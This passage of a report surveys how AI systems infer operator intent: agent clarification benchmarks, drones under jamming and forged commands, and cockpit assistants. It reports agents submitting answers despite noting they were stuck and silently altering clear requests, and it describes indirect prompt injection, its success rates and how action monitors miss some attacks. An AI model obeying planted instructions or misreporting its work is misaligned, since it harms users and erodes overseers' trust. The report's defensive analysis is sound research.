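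Simulated casualties are also unrealistic because a written scenario states who is hurt and how badly. A real medic has to find this out, possibly in the dark or under fire, from someone who may be unconscious. Software with the right priorities is of little use if it misjudges the injury. McVay and colleagues partly address the lack of realism by showing that attributes measured in the assessment predict what people do in a freer virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treat patients and how they react to a threat. This supports the measurement of people's priorities but doesn't test whether the software can act on them with incomplete information.

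No one's life depended on the software's choices in these experiments, so the results can't show whether delegating would save lives. Dstl hopes that delegating would let medics treat larger groups more quickly. Testing this would require comparing how patients fare with and without the software, at least in a realistic exercise with actors or mannequins. In such an exercise, as in an emergency, the medic would also have to delegate decisions before the software had made them, whereas in the trials she could read the decisions before saying whether she trusted the decision-maker.

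## Benchmarks of language-model agents given incomplete instructions

People already give work to language-model agents and see only the finished result. The request may be a sentence or two long, and the agent may take a hundred steps to carry it out. To test how agents handle missing information, researchers take a task with a known right answer and remove necessary details from the request. A simulated user, usually another language model, supplies them if the agent asks. The researchers record how often the agent succeeds and how many questions it asks.

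### Removing the color from a spreadsheet task

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover office work at a simulated company (TheAgentCompany), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) and online tool use (MCP-Atlas). In one office task, the agent has to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with sky-blue header cells (color code #87CEEB) and horizontally centered values.

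A language model first picks out details that could go. It rates each one for criticality (would a wrong value ruin the task?) and guessability (could the agent work it out?), using only 0, 0.5 and 1. It then ranks them by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A required output filename that the agent cannot find scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file scores 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder.

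With the color and alignment removed, the spreadsheet request still includes changing the header color but doesn't specify the new color. If the agent asks which color, the simulated user looks it up in the original request and answers. If the agent asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment. An agent that picks navy blue without asking gets the header wrong.

Finally, Pu and colleagues ran agents on each shortened task several times to find out whether the missing detail mattered. They threw out changes that created a different but complete task, such as asking for all users instead of users aged 18 to 34.

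Vague wording lowered the pass rate more than leaving the detail out. Gemini 3 Flash passed 30% of the candidate tasks when details were deleted, but only 19% when they were replaced with phrases like "a specific shade of blue". Models seem to notice a missing detail more easily, and to guess confidently when the detail is vague. This is a problem for operators, who often say things like "the usual height".

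On the online-tool tasks, questions recovered much of the lost performance. Success here means that at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions allowed | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
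| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Half of these tasks are in the benchmark because agents kept failing them without the missing detail, so the drop in the third column doesn't show how often real requests go wrong. The models differed more on software repair. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Silent guesses and needless questions

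An agent given an incomplete request can fail by silently choosing one interpretation or by asking about everything. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) score both failures in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Their annotators hid three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, one database request is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick".

Most of these gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request.

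The benchmark measures precision, the share of questions that hit a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about. It combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

In April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks when given all the information up front, but 39% and 9% when it had to decide for itself whether to ask for missing information. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong assumptions without detecting that information was missing. Claude often did detect this, and in 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

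Newer models score much higher. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, GPT-6 Astra at 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59%. Some of the rise may come from changes in the testing, because the same ranking lists Opus 4.6 at 38%, compared with 24% overall in April. Even within this ranking, though, the top score is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

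Language-model agents still do much worse when they have to ask for missing information than when their instructions are complete. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 completes 99% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which gives complete instructions, but scores 57% on HiL-Bench, which leaves information out. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and agent software, so missing information may not explain the whole gap.

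In these HiL-Bench scores, a task appears to count as passed if any of three attempts succeeds. If so, a score of 80% could mean a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 27% to 80%. The single-attempt rate matters when an operator can't retry, such as after a drone has dropped its life raft in the wrong place.

A model can also score high and still disregard what the user did say. Fable 5.2 is near the top of this ranking, but in AlShikh's test it often changed clear requests without saying so.

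### How much a question can tell the agent

Information gain measures how much a question is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants:

information gain = H(intent) − average H(intent after the answer)

H is entropy in bits, which equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible intent. If a drone's operator is equally likely to want any of four sites, H is 2 bits. Suppose two of the sites are on the north bank. Asking "Is it on the north bank?" leaves two equally likely sites whatever she answers, so H falls to 1 bit.

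"Is it the bridge?" is a worse question. There is a three-in-four chance that she says no, which leaves three sites, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A yes leaves none, so the average left is 1.19 bits and the question removes only 0.81. If she answers wrongly 10% of the time, even the north-bank question removes only 0.53 bits.

A question can have high information gain even if its answer wouldn't change what the system does. For example, it can remove a full bit of uncertainty by distinguishing between two sites that require the same flight path. This is why the earlier calculation of whether to act, ask or wait used points instead of information gain.

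Real requests have too many possible meanings for an agent to compute this sum. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to approximate it. The small model monitors another agent's work and decides whether to ask the user a question. The researchers know the user's true goal during training, and they reward each question by how much its answer raises the log probability that the model gives to that goal. An answer that raised the probability from one quarter to one half would be worth one bit. Not asking earns zero, and a question can earn less than zero if its answer lowers that probability.

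On τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, the small model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. An off-the-shelf model nearly five times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. With one of the agents, the small model asked customers 4.2 questions per task before training and 1.3 afterward. Training with this reward therefore mainly reduces needless questions.

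The improvement is modest partly because missing information wasn't the main problem. The same agent succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague requests and only 18% of the time when it had the customer's full wishes from the start, so asking better questions could not have fixed most of its failures.

### Training a model when to ask

An agent's question can be informative but still unnecessary. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that rewards the choice of when to ask separately from the choice of what to ask.

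In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", received the same question again, and incorrectly answered 131,028. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and correctly answered 73,260.

The reward for what to ask is again based on information gain. It compares how likely a frozen copy of the model is to find the right answer with and without the user's reply. The copy is frozen so that the measure doesn't change as the model learns. The reward for when to ask is 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and −0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. The model gets no reward for correctly not asking.

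| Version of the model | Asks when the query is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Answer score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Instructed to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Instructed to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for what to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
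| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

With instructions alone, models either guessed silently or asked indiscriminately, and the model that could choose whether to ask did so more often for clear queries than for ambiguous ones. The reward for when to ask greatly reduced silent guesses but increased needless questions. The reward for what to ask made the answers to the models' questions more useful.

The share of CIGAsk's questions that are needless depends on how common ambiguous queries are. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. In 1,000 queries, CIGAsk would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would therefore be needless, and a busy operator might well stop answering them.

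Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask about gaps in its instructions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap, lost 0.1 for each one that didn't, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Precision and recall both rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something general about noticing gaps. But the test had only 30 tasks in each field.

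Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to get agents to ask for clarification when a request is incomplete, without training them. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because many shirts nearly match a detailed description, or because the user only said "find me a shirt". Only the second problem calls for a question. Matsnev has the agent report two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request is. If the second number reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask.

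He tested five models on a shopping site and in a simulated household, and made half of the requests incomplete, as in "put a mug somewhere". Compared with a single confidence number, the separate score raised F1 by about 0.28 on average. (F1 here combines the share of the agent's interruptions that concerned incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests it caught.)

F1 scores averaged 0.68 in the household and 0.46 on the shopping site. An agent that asked about every request would score 0.67 on both, since half of its questions would be justified and it would miss no request that needed one. The separate score clearly reduces silent guessing compared with a single number, but the F1 averages are weak evidence that the agents had learned to tell which requests needed a question.

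In the household, 94% of GPT-5.1's interruptions concerned incomplete requests, but it caught only 48% of such requests. On the shopping site, it caught 11%. Average task success was slightly lower than with the single-number method, at 27.0% compared with 28.6%. Matsnev thinks this is because the agents put effort into debating the request that could have gone into the task.

### When an answer comes too late

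Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, stopped the agents from asking questions, and inserted the missing detail at a set point in the work, as if the user had just remembered it. The percentages below again give the rate of at least one success in three attempts.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% | Complete from the start |
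|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, software repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, software repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In tasks with online tools, agents that learned the goal early did nearly as well as those that had it from the start, but learning it halfway through the task barely helped. Everything an agent does depends on the goal, so work done toward the wrong goal is wasted. A missing data source affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring.

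Gulati and colleagues also state that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their figures don't support this as a general rule, since late answers on software repair still did better than no answers by a good margin. The main evidence for it is the 25% result when a data source was supplied late, compared with 33% when it was never supplied, a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of task and model.

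On their own, the agents asked questions late or not at all. Each was tested in 100 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, and its first question came on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking every question at the start wouldn't work, because most of the gaps in HiL-Bench tasks become visible only during the work. A sensible compromise is to confirm the goal before starting and ask other questions as they come up. Confirming the goal first matters even more for a drone that may lose its radio link, since a mistake about the goal would be the most serious and the start may be its only chance to ask.

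### Users who change their minds

Users can change their minds even after giving complete instructions. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 test tasks into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requests before asking for the result. The user might ask for a program in one language, switch to another, and drop a requirement. The researchers kept a withdrawn request in the test only if following it would change the grade.

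Eight models got 58–64% of the tasks fully right when they received the final request in one message, but only 18–26% in the hardest conversations. Length alone didn't cause the drop. The average score was 0.78 for a single message and 0.47 for conversations in which the request changed, but 0.73 for control conversations with the same number of messages and no changes.

Summarizing the conversation didn't reliably help, because a summary can preserve both the old wish and the new one. A separate model that kept a list of current wishes and deleted conclusions based on abandoned ones raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47 on conversations of medium difficulty. A perfect list raised it to 0.55. Agents could still see the old conversation, so old wishes interfered even when the agents knew the current ones.

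An operator can reduce this loss by restating the whole instruction after she changes it. When Zhang and colleagues had the simulated user do this in a test with live tools, they no longer found the loss they had measured in that test.

In most of these conversations the agent hadn't yet acted, but other benchmarks change the request while the agent is working. The similarly named *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts agents with additions, revisions and retractions during web tasks, and *DynaRev* (2026) revises the goal when the agent reaches a milestone, such as completing a search. *EgoUseBench* (2026) is closer to the case of a drone already halfway to the wrong site, because the effects of earlier actions remain after the request changes. The agent may also ask for clarification.

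### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users in these studies are always available, never tire of questions and tell the truth. Some also give hints that a person wouldn't. In HiL-Bench, an agent that asks about something other than the missing information gets the reply "irrelevant question". Asking lowers its precision somewhat, but the agent can infer from the reply that it should ask about something else. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user stricter than usual during training, because a helpful one would reveal the goal in response to generic questions and the model would learn to ask them.

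Pu and colleagues came closest to testing a busy user. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The "busy" instruction reduced the number of questions over 300 attempts from 266 to 124. It also reduced the benefit of being able to ask from 25.6 to 16.7 points of partial credit, so it suppressed some useful questions along with the needless ones. But only the agent's instructions changed. The "busy" user still answered every question, which an operator dealing with a flood might not do.

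Simulated users also have exact goals, because the original task defines them, whereas real people often don't know exactly what they want. In sessions with human participants, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people had their own ideas of what was good enough and didn't think to mention some personal context. They also changed their minds partway through, and the agent then struggled to backtrack.

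The same work found that when a task had several reasonable answers, the benchmark's official answer was the one that was easiest to reach. In a task about comparing shipping prices, the official answer was for a non-residential address, because a home address would have required ticking a box. An agent that asked about the address would gain nothing on that benchmark, though a real customer might welcome the question.

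The agent in those sessions made similar assumptions. When looking up prices, it treated the user as a Washington State resident for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, and as a nonresident for the Seattle Aquarium, where visitors tick a box to claim residency.

These sessions did not directly compare real and simulated users. A direct comparison would require giving both the same tasks and agents, and a way to score answers that no simulated user here gives. For example, someone asked about the shade of a spreadsheet header may well reply that she doesn't care, in which case an agent that picked a sensible blue without asking would have been right.

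## Tests under jamming, deception and planted instructions

Those benchmarks included no adversary. An adversary may cut an operator's link to her machine, forge her signals, or leave the link alone and work out her plans by watching.

### A drone that loses its link

Jamming drowns out the radio link between a drone and its operator. In the war in Ukraine, some drones now trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Corbett (2025) proposes instead that the operator load a version of the commander's intent into the drone before launch, so the drone can fall back on it if the link fails.

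In Corbett's fictional scenario, a ground unit has a ranked list of enemy systems to find and must pass their positions to artillery. It launches small drones toward the areas where planners expect the targets, but jamming soon isolates the drones. Each drone then reverts to its key tasks, the part of the commander's intent that lists what the force must do. It visits the areas in order and compares what its camera picks up with the list. Without GPS, it estimates its position from motion sensors and a map it builds as it flies. If it finds a match, it calculates the target's coordinates and flies back to where it lost the link, then on toward its operator until it can transmit.

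| Set before launch | Worked out in flight |
|---|---|
| Which areas to search, and in what order | Where the drone is |
| Which objects are targets, and how they rank | Whether an object matches the list |
| What to do if the link fails | Whether the link has failed or returned |
| Which way to fly to report | The target's coordinates |

Everything in the right-hand column concerns the battlefield rather than what the commander wants. In Holder's framework this is type 4 at most, because the drone has to decide how sure to be about a match but never has to change its task when the situation changes. Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of intent to turn into machine inputs, but they are also the part that helps least when the plan fails. If the enemy moved its launchers out of every listed area and onto a road, a soldier who knew why the unit wanted them would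 search the road. A drone with only the list would search the listed areas and find nothing.

Corbett reports no trial of the idea. He writes that the necessary techniques exist but no single military drone combines them, and that there is little research on translating written military orders into machine tasks. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are further along, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes both as already routine in Ukraine.

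### When a stored intent is too old to follow

A drone that is out of contact can't learn that its operator has changed her mind. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that she drops the goal she gave it, as in the goal-switching model. The probability that she still wants it after t minutes is 0.98ᵗ. If acting gains G points when she still wants the goal and loses L when she doesn't, acting beats doing nothing only while

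0.98ᵗ > L / (G + L)

| Action | Gain | Loss | Probability needed | Intent expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a site | 10 | 5 | 33% | 54 minutes |
| Drop the only life raft | 10 | 20 | 67% | 20 minutes |
| Strike a target | 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 30 seconds |

A single time limit for the whole mission would therefore be too strict for photographs or far too loose for weapons. The results also depend on how often plans change. If the rate were 5% a minute instead of 2%, the limit for the life raft would fall from 20 minutes to eight. A designer could estimate the rate from past missions, but plans probably change more often on missions that an enemy thinks are worth jamming.

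Corbett's scenario handles this problem fairly well, because the drone only looks for targets while it is out of contact. When it is back in contact and transmits the coordinates, someone can tell it whether the unit still wants the target hit. The coordinates may be out of date too, since a launcher can drive away and a family can stop beside it. The drone should therefore also send the time of the sighting.

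The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets limits of this kind for weapons. It requires a system to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended. A system that can't do this must stop or get further input from the operator. A jammed weapon can't get that input, so it has to stop. Scharre (2023) notes that the original directive limited only the time.

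The Department of Defense's 2012 version also said that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it could not select and engage targets that an authorized person hadn't already selected. The 2023 version leaves out this sentence, but it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can also switch to choosing its own targets generally needs senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. None of these rules apply to unarmed drones, so a scout drone could follow its operator's old intent indefinitely without violating the directive.

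These rules may change. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the US president ordered that the procedures under the directive be updated. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

### DARPA's plan for groups that keep to intent

An operator of many machines may be able to reach only a few of them, and the enemy may control others. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) invites proposals for groups of AI agents that can carry out long missions in these conditions "in adherence with user intent". Most current groups depend on a central planner, so an adversary who disables or corrupts the planner can stop or mislead all the agents.

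DICE would work without the planner. In one design that DARPA sketches, the user gives the mission to whichever agents she can reach. Each agent can offer to do part of it and broadcast the rest, or pass the mission on, until the agents have covered all of it. If one agent fails, the others bid for its task. Software attached to each agent keeps it in its role and aligned with the mission.

In a briefing of the same title, Jha (2026), who manages the program, set provisional targets:

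| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the group | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Failed or compromised agents it must survive | 20%, ordinary failures only | 20%, which may lie and collude | 33% |
| Steps for which each agent must stay in role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

DICE has no results yet. Proposals were due on August 25, 2026, and DARPA told bidders to budget for a start in February 2027. On that schedule, the first comparison with a centrally planned group would come in September 2027. All the tests will be in simulation. To imitate a compromised agent, the organizers will instruct an agent to misbehave. This tests how the group copes with a compromised agent, but not how easily an enemy could compromise one. Separate tests will give individual agents misleading or malicious information.

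An agent can also stay in its role without serving the user's intent. One that guards a supply route might keep guarding it for 10,000 steps after the user has abandoned the route. A mission's purpose can also be lost as the mission passes from agent to agent. If each handover preserves the purpose 99% of the time, it survives 20 handovers only 82% of the time. DARPA asks bidders how each agent would represent the mission's goals and limits, and how it would detect that it was departing from them.

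### When the nudge may be forged

In the three-goal example with β = 1, one nudge to the right raised the probability of Bridge to 62%. That assumed the nudge came from the operator. Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an adversary controls the link and would send "right" whatever her goal. The probability of a right nudge under each goal becomes

P(right | goal) = 0.8 × P(she nudges right | goal) + 0.2

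This gives 0.30 for North, 0.90 for Bridge and 0.60 for South. Multiplying by the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.15, 0.27 and 0.12, so the posterior probability of Bridge is 0.27 / 0.54 = 0.50.

The answer also depends on what the adversary is trying to do:

| Assumed adversary | North | Bridge | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| Sends left or right at random | 22% | 55% | 23% |
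| Always sends right | 27% | 50% | 22% |
| Knows her goal and pushes away from it (at random if it is South) | 32% | 46% | 22% |

Without an adversary, four right nudges in a row were enough to justify flying to Bridge without asking. If an adversary who always sends "right" may control the link for the whole flight, no number of nudges is enough. The probability that the operator wants Bridge peaks at 58% after three nudges. It then falls because an operator would probably nudge some other way eventually, which makes a long run of identical commands evidence of forgery.

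Asking over the same link may not help. The first nudge alone raises the probability that an adversary controls the link from 20% to 37%, because the operator would nudge right only 42% of the time on average. If the adversary would answer with the wrong place, a drone that asked and obeyed the answer would average −3.1 points, using the earlier values of 10 for a correct flight, −20 for a wrong one and −2 for a question. Hovering scores zero, so the drone should hover or ask over a different link.

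Authentication reduces the 0.2 chance of forgery. The controller and the drone share a secret key, and the controller attaches to each command a code computed from the command and the key. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects any command whose code doesn't match. A counter in each message prevents an adversary from reusing a recorded nudge. If these measures lower the chance of forgery to 1%, the probability of Bridge returns to 62%. It can't rise above that, because the code confirms only who sent the nudge and adds no information about what the operator meant by it. Authentication also doesn't stop jamming, and it fails if the adversary captures the controller.

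An adversary can deceive the drone without altering its commands. The Department of Defense's directive lists spoofing and decoys alongside jamming as possible causes of failure. In Corbett's scenario, a convincing dummy launcher would match the target list, and the drone would report it as instructed. False navigation signals could send the drone to the wrong place even if it had correctly inferred where its operator wanted it to go. Better inference of intent doesn't protect against either deception, so the drone needs independent checks on its surroundings, such as a second sensor.

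### When the adversary is watching too

Drones that can't use their radios can still coordinate by watching one another move. This works best if each drone makes its goal obvious early, but an enemy who is watching can then infer the goal too.

In the earlier example of a drone on a hill, North was four steps ahead and three to the left, and Bridge was four ahead and three to the right. Suppose an observer starts with even odds and applies the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. Each sideways step multiplies the odds in favor of the place on that side by about 7.4, and a step forward leaves them unchanged. The drone is going to Bridge:

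| Route | Total steps | Observer's probability of Bridge after one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right three times, then forward | 7 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Forward four times, then right | 7 | 50% | 88% |
| Left once, forward four times, then right | 9 | 12% | 12% |

The second route hides the goal for four steps without lengthening the flight. The third adds two steps and makes an observer think the drone is going to North. In 2017, Masters and Sardina studied how to plan such routes under the name deceptive path planning.

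A teammate who starts with the same information as the enemy will be misled just as much. To show the goal to the teammate but hide it from the enemy, the operator has to give the teammate information the enemy lacks. A briefing before takeoff might put the teammate's probability of Bridge at 90%. It stays there while the drone flies forward, and the enemy's stays at 50%. But if the drone starts with a step left, the teammate's probability drops to 55%. To prevent this, the operator would also have to tell the teammate to expect a feint, or agree beforehand that a step left means Bridge.

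The same conflict can arise between an operator and her own drone. If she steers left to mislead the enemy, shared-control software may infer that she wants North and start pulling the drone that way. The better she hides her goal, the more the software works against her. An encrypted signal telling the software to stop inferring her goal from her steering would solve this, if the link still works. Under Corbett's fallback, the drone flies back toward its operator to report, which also shows the enemy roughly where she is. That is a good reason to send it to a prearranged point some distance from her.

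### Planted instructions for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads its operator's request and then web pages, files and messages that other people wrote. Some of that text may be written to look like an instruction from the operator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An agent that obeys may send private data to a stranger or make a fraudulent payment while appearing to do its job.

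In inverse-planning terms, planted text resembles the adversary who sends "right" whatever the goal. It would be on the page whatever the operator wanted, so it should not change the agent's estimate of her intent. Ignoring it is difficult because the model receives the operator's words and the planted text in the same context and has to keep track of which words are hers.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to measure how often such attacks succeed, and reported the evaluation in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs tested versions of two coding agents that were current in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

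| Agent | Successful attacks with an automated check on actions | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The check cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two thirds. Almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without the check, so most of their resistance in this test came from the models themselves.

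None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with the check on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Ten attempts at one scenario are far from independent, though, and counting each of the 72 scenarios as a single trial raises that limit to about 4%. The attacks had also been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an adversary who tuned them to the model in use might do better. An adversary could also keep trying. If each attempt had a 5.83% chance of success, twelve independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

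The evaluation used the same browser connection for both agents and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results. The figures therefore compare particular versions under particular conditions, and both companies have since released newer models.

Two parts of Anthropic's check address planted instructions. One scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other compares each action with what the user wants. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the action check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check initially missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among attacks that Anthropic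 never had access to, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

A stricter defense labels text by its source and lets only the operator's own messages set goals or grant permission. If a web page contains an order to forward a file, the system may note the order, but the order carries no authority. Before a risky action, the system checks that the action serves a request from the operator. If it doesn't, the system stops or asks her.

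This works less well when she delegates. If she tells the agent to follow the setup guide in a folder, the guide gains some authority, and the agent has to infer how much. She probably wants it to install the listed programs, but not to upload her passwords, even if step nine calls for it. Labels can also disappear when an agent summarizes a page or hands work to another agent, so the system has to preserve them. A planted falsehood can work without any authority to give orders, as when a page redirects a delivery by wrongly reporting that a bridge is closed.

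Both tracing and checking actions against intent work best when the operator's request is specific. If she asks the system to "archive the newsletters in my inbox", very few actions fit the request, so an attempt to forward a bank statement stands out. If she asks it to "sort out my inbox", many more actions could fit, and a planted instruction is much more likely to pass for something she wanted.

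## Cockpit trials and military exercises

In the 1990s, the US Army spent nearly $80 million on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, software meant to act as an extra crew member in attack and scout helicopters. It inferred what the two pilots were trying to do and rearranged their displays accordingly. Chris Miller, whose argument for having operators call "plays" came up earlier in this report, helped design it.

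### A cockpit that followed its crew

The software held a model of every task a crew could perform in the aircraft, and a version of this model prepared before takeoff laid out the tasks in the mission plan. During the flight, a task became active or complete when the pilots' actions or outside events met its conditions. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) explains that a component called the crew intent estimator also compared the pilots' actions with the plan. If their actions fitted a different set of tasks, the estimator changed the list of active tasks.

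Suppose the crew is flying toward its target and comes under rifle fire, which the helicopter's sensors can't detect. The pilots swerve, swing a weapon around and start talking on the radio. The estimator matches this pattern to a stored template for "actions on contact", the Army's drill for meeting an enemy unexpectedly, and makes that the active task. Threat symbols then replace route markings on the map, the map zooms in on the area around the threat, and pop-up windows move out of the way.

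The software scored possible layouts to choose among them, and it deducted points for putting information where the pilots didn't expect it. It could still move something important to an unusual place if the benefit was large enough.

Changing a display is a fairly safe use of an uncertain inference, because the pilot can change it back. By Horvitz's calculation, a low penalty for mistakes justifies acting without asking. But if the software wrongly infers that a crew has stopped to deal with a threat, it removes the route markings the crew needs to fly straight past the enemy.

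### Eight pilots in a simulator

In early 1998, four crews of two pilots tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Arizona. Each pilot had about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours in a classroom. The crews received realistic orders, sometimes with a change of mission partway through, and chose their own tactics. Each crew flew two long missions with the associate and two without it. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors and weapons in both cases.

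Average workload scores on a standard questionnaire fell from 57 without the associate to 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. The questionnaire's time-pressure score fell from 62 to 46. Pilots also rated their own effectiveness more than half a point higher on a five-point scale across four kinds of mission task.

The intent estimator contributed only part of this. The associate also included software that merged sensor reports and six planners that suggested routes, attacks and ways to survive. Researchers switched all of it on or off together in the trial. Intent estimation worked for just one task, actions on contact. Pilots said it "frequently" recognized this task when it should have (4.15 out of 5). They rated false alarms at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". Miller and Hannen listed deliberate attacks as a situation the estimator needed to handle better, which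 makes sense because a planned attack shares many movements with an unplanned fight.

These are pilots' impressions, and Miller and Hannen were still analyzing the objective performance data when they published. All eight pilots left every display change on, although they could have switched any of them off. That is a good sign, but even if three in ten helicopter pilots would have switched something off, there was a 6% chance that a group of eight would include none of them.

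The Army then flew the system for about a year in a modified Apache helicopter. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) report more than 90 flight tests but give no measurements from them. The simulator trial is therefore much better evidence of what the associate did for its crews, even though they faced no real enemy fire.

### Four buttons for correcting the estimate

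Pilots who share a cockpit spend up to a third of their time telling each other what they are doing and what they plan to do next. The designers gave the associate a limited way to share the same kind of information. Four lit buttons on each pilot's panel showed its current estimates of the mission phase, the pilot's main task, the copilot's main task and its own main task. If an estimate was wrong, a pilot could press that button and choose a different one.

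A pilot could use the buttons to tell the software that she didn't intend to attack and didn't want help attacking. In earlier associate systems, pilots had mostly set such limits before the mission. The pilots who tried the buttons rated them 4.25 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant "of considerable use", though some complained that they hadn't had enough training with them.

In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller (2001) argue that such a display would be necessary even if the software never made a mistake. Suppose you are driving home with a navigation system and decide during a phone call to stop for milk. The system tells you to turn right. It may have detected your change of plan, or it may still be directing you home. Unless it displays the destination, you can't tell whether to follow it, however accurate it has been before.

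The same argument applies more strongly in a cockpit. Even if a silent system is always right, the pilot must either trust it blindly or work out from its actions what it has inferred. Miller and Dorneich report that pilots were often unwilling to use associates in realistic conditions unless they could control or at least override them. Miller and Dorneich, both experienced engineers, also warn designers against "relying too heavily on inferred operator state or intent", which they present as their opinion. The simulator trial didn't test the system without the buttons, so it can't show how much they added to pilots' acceptance of the rest of the system.

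### Calling a play

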